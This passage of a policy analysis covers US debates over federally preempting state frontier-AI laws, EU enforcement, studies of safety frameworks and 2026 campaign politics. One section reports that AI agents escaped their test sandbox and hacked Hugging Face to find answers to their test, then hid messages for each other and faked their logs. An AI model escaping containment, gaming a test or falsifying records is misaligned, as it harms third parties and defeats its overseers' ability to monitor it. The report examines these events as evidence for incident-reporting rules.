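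The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a different legal argument. On July 1 it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast. The statement treats state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The commission can publish its opinion about a conflict, but a policy statement doesn't bind a court as a valid rule would. The argument is particularly weak against the frontier laws because Congress hasn't imposed general safety duties on frontier developers. A state deadline for reporting incidents, for example, has no federal deadline to conflict with.

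Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic bias, might have tested some of these arguments in court. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but legislators rewrote the law before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The new version relies mainly on notices, and EPIC said that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have encouraged the rewrite, but the original law was already controversial in the state.

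As of late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still considered it uncertain whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress acted. Even a ruling on Colorado's old law might have had little bearing on SB 53, because a duty to prevent biased decisions raises different questions from a duty to publish a safety framework.

### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies need requirements they can follow in all 50 states. At the December 1 panel he warned that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses might leave states where compliance was too difficult, Keith reported.

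Conflicting definitions are a bigger problem than conflicting deadlines, because a company can meet every deadline by meeting the shortest one. If ten states define an "incident" differently, a company's lawyers have to check each event against all ten definitions, possibly within 24 hours. The three current frontier laws share nearly all their definitions, so this is mostly a concern about future laws. The argument about small businesses is also weak against frontier laws, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

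Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as he assumes, and the extra tax revenue fell in proportion, the total would be about $320 billion. If preemption had no effect on adoption, the total would be about $39 billion.

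The estimate also covers far more than frontier laws. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Section 9 would affect only a few of those laws, so supporters can't fairly credit the FRONTIER Act with close to the full $600 billion.

A better argument for uniformity is that one state's rule can affect people who couldn't vote for the legislators who wrote it. Developers sell the same model everywhere, so if Illinois sets the strictest rule, it affects the price and availability of models in Ohio too. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported. Her warning would be more persuasive if the state laws slowed research, but they mostly require documents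 and reports.

A federal floor would give the industry little of what it wants. It would cancel the weaker state rules, which cost a company little more once it has met the federal one, and leave the stricter rules that Schruers worries about. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two other trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. They have less reason to support a floor than they had to support that draft.

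### The case for state authority

The three states passed their laws while Congress passed none, and the federal drafters then borrowed California's wording. This is roughly what Fiefia means by calling states "laboratories of democracy". If Congress had blocked state frontier laws in 2024, it would have had no tested text to copy and no experience with mandatory safety frameworks to learn from.

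States are also still adding to their rules. On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes the recommendations as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight. Section 9 could block the parts that depend on disclosures, audits or incident reports.

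Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's freeze. They predicted the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The July bill answers part of this complaint by covering fewer subjects, but it would restrict states for longer. If the federal rules prove too weak in 2030, states still wouldn't be able to strengthen them on those subjects, and Congress would have to act again.

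Bullock thinks this loss of future laws matters far more than the loss of existing ones. In his view, the current state laws were always meant as a foundation, and states will probably pass stronger ones as the risks become harder to deny. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly said that the June draft turned the floor into a ceiling.

But a state that acts quickly can make mistakes that affect the whole country, and it may lack the staff to correct them. States also can't see classified evidence about weapons or negotiate with China. Fiefia himself said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states deal with issues like children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

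### Trading one rule for one rule

Bullock takes a middle position, arguing that Congress should displace a state duty only when it puts a robust federal duty in its place. He would accept losing state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports in exchange for strong federal versions of all three.

Section 9 comes much closer to this trade than the June draft did. It names the same three subjects and leaves most other state laws alone. But it could still block some state requirements without replacing them with equivalent federal ones. A state could lose the power to require incident reports from small developers that the federal law doesn't cover. It might also be unable to require an assessment of whether a large developer's safeguards are adequate, even though the federal bill requires that assessment only from very large developers.

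Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law and leave any direct conflicts to ordinary implied preemption. States could still add their own requirements, but if the federal law were strong enough, they would have little reason to, and companies would get most of the uniformity they want without an express ban on state laws.

One-to-one replacement seems the best of these options for catastrophic risk, provided that each federal duty displaces state rules only on the same subject, only for the developers it covers, and only once it is in force. States could still regulate everyone else. Putting an expiry date on the limits on states would also help, because Congress would then have to show every few years that the federal rules were good enough to justify keeping the states out.

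## What has happened where the rules already bind?

California has been able to fine developers under SB 53 since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to do so under the EU AI Act since August. By early December, neither had announced a penalty. But researchers have measured what companies promise in their safety frameworks and how those promises change, and an AI cyberattack in July tested the rules on reporting incidents.

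### What the frameworks promise

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most of them could have promised much more by adopting practices already in use at other companies.

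These scores rate written frameworks, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. The benchmark is also demanding for a young industry. But vague wording matters under SB 53, which holds companies to what they have written. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and an official would struggle to prove that a company had failed to consider something.

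The scores predate SB 53, so they can't show whether the law improved the frameworks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable scoring of the 2026 versions.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions of companies' frameworks. Of the changes it found, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment.

Readers often can't learn this from the company's own account of the revision. Suppose a company drops a promise to have outsiders test every model. The change is announced if the company states it in the changelog, partly announced if the company lists only "updates to our approach to outside testing", and silent if it doesn't mention outside testing at all. Zhu found that 30 percent of material changes were silent, and 64 percent were either silent or partly announced. That combined share was 70 percent for weakened commitments and 52 percent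 for strengthened ones.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. One of Anthropic's Claude language models did the first round of coding, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, and no second person coded them independently. The study also includes versions from before SB 53, so it describes the companies' habits more than the law's effect.

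SB 53 makes a large developer give reasons for a material change to its framework, but it doesn't require a list of changes. Two companies have handled revisions very differently:

- xAI, whose framework Bullock calls "barebones", has published five versions and no account of what changed in any of the four revisions.
- Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemized changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. It also commits the company to giving reasons within 30 days of a material update.

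Anthropic's record is much fuller, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them. xAI's silence isn't necessarily a violation, since the state requirement covers only material changes made after the law took effect.

### An allegation and a subpoena in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that level of risk but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

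OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. That report described a narrower requirement. No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the dispute. If a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favor when it releases a model, the state will find it hard to enforce the original promise.

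The accusation came from outsiders reading published documents, much as Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted. The group's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders can spot a mismatch between two public documents, but they can't tell whether a company ran a test it claims to have run.

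By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't establish a violation. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

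There are no public statistics yet on incidents reported under SB 53. The law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her remark suggests that legislators have little information about compliance, but it doesn't show that companies are breaking the law.

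### Europe's first demands for information

Most leading American developers have signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice, with Meta the main exception. There is little independent evidence on whether signing changed their behavior. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared the transparency of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. Signatories scored 27.6 on average, and other developers scored 26.3.

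Almost all of that small difference came from documents about how customers may use a model, where signatories scored 63.0 percent and the others 46.8 percent. Most signatories in the sample sell access to their models, so they need usage policies anyway. Signing made no visible difference to what they disclosed about training data or computing costs. The comparison covers only transparency, so it can't show whether signatories follow the Code's safety chapter.

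The European Commission first used its new powers on August 29, when the AI Office sent two sets of binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies received some of the August requests.

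A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, but receiving a request doesn't mean that it has broken the law.

On November 6 the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

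Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible later step. The Commission has not publicly ordered any developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model under these rules. This is unsurprising, because its enforcement powers began only four months ago and it usually has to gather evidence first.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. Nobody was physically hurt.

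Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents were responsible. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. It's unclear when that contact began.

The table uses July 21 as the latest date on which OpenAI could have learned that its agents were involved.

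| Rules | Was the attack reportable? | Latest deadline | Who would receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California officials say no | August 5 | Office of Emergency Services |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | July 26 | AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, if it had been law | Probably, as a loss of control | July 24 | Under Secretary for AI Security, and state attorneys general who had opted in |

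#### California

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than catastrophic damage, so SB 53 could have required a report only under its provision for models that deceive their developers. That provision applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and apparently not to find out whether its models would deceive the company. They think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and was far from causing mass casualties. They conclude that the incident was arguably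 not reportable.

They were writing in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. These findings make deception much easier to show. They also strengthen the argument about catastrophic risk, because hundreds of agents that attack a company and falsify their records would be harder to stop if they were attempting something worse.

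By then, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services had told legislators at the August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The official view is defensible, but it leaves the developer to judge whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk before the state has the information to check that judgment.

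Officials might have learned little even from a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena note that state laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. They want officials to be able to ask how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

On August 21 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals but said the protections might still be necessary. Monitoring can help companies detect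 escapes they would otherwise miss, which a shorter reporting deadline can't do.

#### The EU Code and the FRONTIER Act

The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the attack on Hugging Face fits that description well. But at least one of the models was unreleased, and the EU's rules may not cover models that a company uses only internally. The Commission also couldn't fine anyone in July. Virkkunen says OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless reported incidents to the AI Office, but she didn't say when.

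The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would have required a report if the attack counted as a loss of control. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but there is a strong case that it covers agents that leave a closed test and attack another company. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, so the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting that activity might have fallen well before the attack. A report in May could have let officials ask about the test environment before July.

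### Access, independence and capacity

The best public account of the attack comes from METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI allowed to investigate. OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13. Mission Local reported that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could establish a good deal about the agents' behavior but not when OpenAI knew enough to act, which would matter most to an enforcer.

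A legal right of access would help, and the FRONTIER Act would give licensed assessors one. It would also require their reports to describe any material limits on their access, so readers could at least see what the developer had withheld.

Governments have had trouble getting access too. By May 2026, European officials had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission's power to demand access did not take effect until August, so this record shows the weakness of voluntary access more than that of the present law.

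#### Who picks the auditor

Bullock argues that auditors who depend on AI companies for business will compete to be undemanding. Nobody has tested this on frontier AI audits, because mandatory ones haven't started. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly selected a group of factories whose auditors were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Inspectors rechecked some of these auditors' readings.

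Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. But it supports Trahan's plan to have the government assign evaluators, and suggests that the FRONTIER Act's ban on fees tied to results may not be enough if companies still choose the auditor.

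The rechecks may be hard to copy for AI models because two competent assessors can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, whereas an inspector can return to a smokestack and measure the same pollutant. Compliance audits are easier to repeat if the framework contains specific promises, but most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored didn't contain enough of them.

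#### A small pool of experts

In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53. They said California needed to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The guide's list of contributors gives some idea of how small the field is. By the time the guide appeared, one of its 18 writers and advisers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to OpenAI, and a third had joined the California office that receives incident reports.

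Those moves make independence harder to define, although they don't show that anyone's advice was biased, and governments benefit when experts join them. A rule against hiring assessors who have worked for any frontier developer would exclude many of the people best able to do the job, so a waiting period between employers might be more practical than a permanent ban.

### What a quiet year would prove

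None of this evidence can show whether the rules have made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year without a law and 0.5 percent with it. The law has halved the danger, but the chance of a year with no catastrophe has risen only from 99 percent to 99.5 percent. If p is the annual probability and n the number of years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is

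(1 − p)^n

Regulators would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out an annual risk of 1 percent with the usual statistical confidence, because the chance of seeing no catastrophe at that level of risk takes that long to fall below 5 percent. The models would be very different long before then.

Comparing companies before and after the law doesn't solve the problem. All 12 companies in the 2025 scoring had published frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so their existence isn't evidence that the law worked. A higher score wouldn't prove a company was safer either, since nobody has shown how closely the scores match the risk.

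Smaller incidents are a better source of evidence because there are more of them, but a simple count can mislead. If companies report 10 escapes one year and 15 the next, their models may have become more dangerous, or the companies may have become better at noticing escapes or may be running more agents. If agent activity grew from one million hours to three million, for example, the rate fell from 10 escapes per million hours to 5. Officials would therefore also need the hours of agent activity and the share of it that the company monitored. The FRONTIER Act doesn't list those figures among the contents of an incident report, but the Under Secretary could add them by regulation.

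## What decides which federal version passes?

From January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote in either chamber of Congress. But they will be four senators short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto whatever passes. A federal law that leaves stronger state laws in force (a floor) therefore needs some Republican support. A law that overrides them (a ceiling) needs Democratic leaders to schedule it and at least 16 Democratic votes in the Senate. If neither side gives way, Congress will pass no law, as has been the case so far.

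### Two failed attempts in 2025

Ted Cruz, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in Trump's 2025 tax bill. Budget bills of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so supporters didn't need 60 votes. Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, and two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

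Republican and Democratic opponents had different complaints. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and disliked a provision that put popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn worried about state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. IAPP reported that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called even this compromise "another giveaway to tech companies" and said it would shield them from lawsuits as well as regulation.

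Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99–1 on July 1, 2025. Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

The margin exaggerates how many senators oppose preemption. After the deal collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from voting for it, since it was about to lose. Blackburn's objection was also conditional. According to MeriTalk, she said Congress couldn't block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. A senator with that view might accept preemption in exchange for federal protections, which the moratorium didn't offer.

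In November 2025 Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly supported the effort. California had already passed SB 53 by then. People familiar with the talks said the aim was to head off regulation there and in New York, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

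Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed the provision, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported. A letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025) said the 99–1 vote had already shown bipartisan opposition, and objected to using federal funding to pressure states. On December 2, Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Nine days later, Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

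Both attempts at preemption attached it to a bill that Congress badly wanted to pass. Supporters therefore didn't have to win a vote on preemption alone, but negotiators could easily save the larger bill by dropping the provision.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bargain

Obernolte wanted a single national standard, and Trahan wanted binding oversight of the most powerful models. Unlike the 2025 proposals, their June 2026 draft offered an exchange. States would lose power over model development for three years, and developers would have to follow federal safety rules.

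The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft "the best chance yet for significant federal action", but industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said the federation would welcome serious regulation but opposed any preemption of state authority over AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called restricting states "a generational mistake", MeriTalk reported. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call.

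Stronger federal duties would answer the complaint about weak safety rules, but they wouldn't satisfy the AFL-CIO, which objects to preemption however good the federal rules are. Bullock is easier to win over because he would trade state duties for equivalent federal ones. The July bill, which limited states on fewer subjects, could therefore gain support from people like him without ending the unions' opposition.

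Few Democrats publicly supported the draft, either. Besides Trahan, the sponsors named only Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters. Democrats had fought preemption six months earlier, so many of them would have had to reverse their position to support the draft.

The bills that Obernolte and Trahan split off from the draft cover topics such as federal research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training and the workforce. Saxena first reports that 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee, but later says that only the bills assigned to that committee did. The FRONTIER Act went to committee separately and grew from five co-sponsors at its introduction to 11 by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

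Splitting the package let the less controversial parts advance without an agreement on preemption. It also reduced the pressure on members to accept preemption, because a member who wants money for teacher training can now vote for it without also voting to limit state law. Obernolte's plan to recombine the bills for a December vote would have restored that pressure.

On September 16, Sam Liccardo of California and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. "We need to get Jay's legislation done," Liccardo said the next day. He thought disclosure, transparency and outside audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both supported them.

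### What companies, unions and states want

The table shows what each group has said or done in public. The last column is an inference about what each group would probably accept.

| Group | Public position or action | Probable preference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants a statute that requires risk assessments and lets the government block unsafe models | Strong federal duties, probably with either kind of preemption |
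| OpenAI | Published a plan for a federal framework; asked California to strengthen SB 53 | One national system with some binding duties |
| Google | Signed the voluntary September accord | Unclear |
| Meta | Backed the 2025 moratorium; signed the accord | A ceiling |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Wants a "harmonized national approach" | A ceiling |
| AFL-CIO | Opposes preempting state authority over AI | No preemption, or at most a floor |
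| ARI | Opposed the June draft's limits on states; wants government evaluation of models | A floor |
| State legislators | 203 signed a letter against the June draft's three-year freeze | No preemption, or a floor |

Companies that support preemption usually say they want consistent rules, but critics suspect they want fewer rules of any kind. One test of their motives is whether a company or trade group supports a national standard that includes real duties. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council passed that test by supporting the June draft, though its duties would have lasted only about two years.

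The evidence on CCIA is less clear. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. CCIA wasn't among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, Broadband Breakfast reported. A group that wanted only uniformity might have welcomed that bill, but absence from a list of endorsements is weak evidence of opposition. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", according to Keith. If he means it, a federal law strong enough that states rarely went further might satisfy him.

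Other groups also have interests beyond their stated reasons. State legislators who defend state authority are also defending their own power. Unions may find it easier to win in friendly state capitols than in Congress. Anthropic says it supports regulation because the technology is dangerous, and Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. But regulation would also cost Anthropic's smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. Anthropic may be sincere and still benefit, and its motive doesn't determine whether the policy is good.

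OpenAI's position is harder to determine because its president, Greg Brockman, has personally financed the campaign for lighter rules. His donations are not company policy, but lawmakers may reasonably consider both.

### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

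| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Prominent donors | Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman |
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races uncalled |
| New York primary involving Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

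*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Carson, who leads ARI, co-founded Public First. The safety advocates are therefore less separate from the industry than their name suggests, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic decides what ARI says.

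Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the group supported many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading such a rate can be by breaking down the results of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Nobody seems to have published the same breakdown for Leading the Future.

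The Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat was a better test. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, ran and lost. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on that one candidate, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

The victory also lost Leading the Future support from two donors. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him the industry had realized how unpopular it was.

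Campaign spending didn't always get donors what they wanted either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads backing Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost her seat despite a late $4.1 million effort to support her.

Two of the winning candidates Public First backed may matter more than the totals. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original AI Act, will enter the House in January. They are unlikely to vote for a bill that overrides the kind of law they wrote, and they can explain the details to colleagues.

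#### Did voters ask for frontier regulation?

In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers played a major or crucial role in their choice of candidate for Congress.

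These results show that voters are worried, but not which bill they want. The 56 percent figure combines frontier models with data centers, and a voter angry about electricity prices may have no opinion on incident reports. None of the three questions was about preemption. The election result also had other causes. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) traced the campaign's main themes to the cost of living and perceived corruption.

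Even so, a member of Congress who is unsure what voters want has good reason now to fear looking too close to the AI industry. Bores said after the election that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

### Four Republicans, or eleven

Democrats won 260 House seats and Republicans won 173, with two Louisiana runoffs due on December 12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026) and CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting independents who vote with them. The table assumes that every seat is filled, everyone votes and all Democrats agree.

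| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won both runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans instead of 30 to override a veto. The Senate numbers would stay the same.

Democrats won't all agree on AI, so the real requirement is higher. If d Democratic senators oppose a bill, its supporters need

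4 + d

The bill would need Republican votes to end debate. If Bernie Sanders and four colleagues refused to support anything weaker than a ban on superintelligence, it would need nine Republicans. A floor weak enough to attract them might lose more Democrats.

Even if all 44 Republicans supported a ceiling, it would need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes. In November, 14 Democrats and one independent joined most Republicans to pass a bill speeding up permits for data centers and energy projects on federal land, by 62 votes to 33 (Utah Public Radio, *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step forward*, 2026). Those 15 votes and all 44 Republicans would make 59, one too few.

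That bill passed the Senate about two months after its introduction, so Congress can still move quickly on a disputed technology bill when two senators from each party write it together. No such group has yet formed behind one frontier AI bill.

#### Where would four Republicans come from?

Cruz said in November that he hoped both parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Josh Hawley has sponsored bills on mandatory testing and on liability for AI agents. Jerry Moran helped write the 2024 plan to license frontier models. None of the three appears to have endorsed Trahan's revised bill, and Cruz has been trying to limit state rules for longer than almost anyone.

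The elections removed some possible Republican partners. Democrats won the Maine seat held by Susan Collins, one of the Republicans who offered the amendment against the moratorium. A Democrat is a more reliable vote than a sympathetic Republican, but the remaining Republicans may be harder to persuade.

Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and she doesn't need his vote in the House, where Democrats could lose 42 of their own members and still have 218 votes. But Senate Republicans would find it easier to support a bill with a Republican co-author, so she could lose votes there if she drops him to protect state laws.

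#### Would Trump sign it?

Before the election, Trump said he would "become Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", NPR reported. On November 20 he said he might work with Democrats on health care. Two days later he wrote that it would be "very hard for me to work with Chuck Schumer" as Senate majority leader, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on December 1.

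As of December 4, Trump was still encouraging AI companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press. He doesn't appear to have said whether he would sign either version of the FRONTIER Act. His administration's record suggests he is less likely to sign a version that sets a minimum standard and lets states go further. In March 2026, it asked Congress to override state laws it considered burdensome, and it called a Utah bill with many of the same duties as the FRONTIER Act "unfixable".

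Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown research center, suggested that Democrats align their proposals with other parts of that March framework, such as protecting children and preventing higher electricity costs. This might let Trump claim some of the proposals as his own. But preemption is also part of the framework, so he might demand at least a limited ceiling on state rules in return for signing frontier duties into law. Daniels acknowledged that Democrats would struggle to reach a deal with the White House that also satisfied their own voters.

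### Which committee writes the bill?

Two House committees share H.R. 9925, and other AI bills have gone to still more. Each committee can delay a bill or change it.

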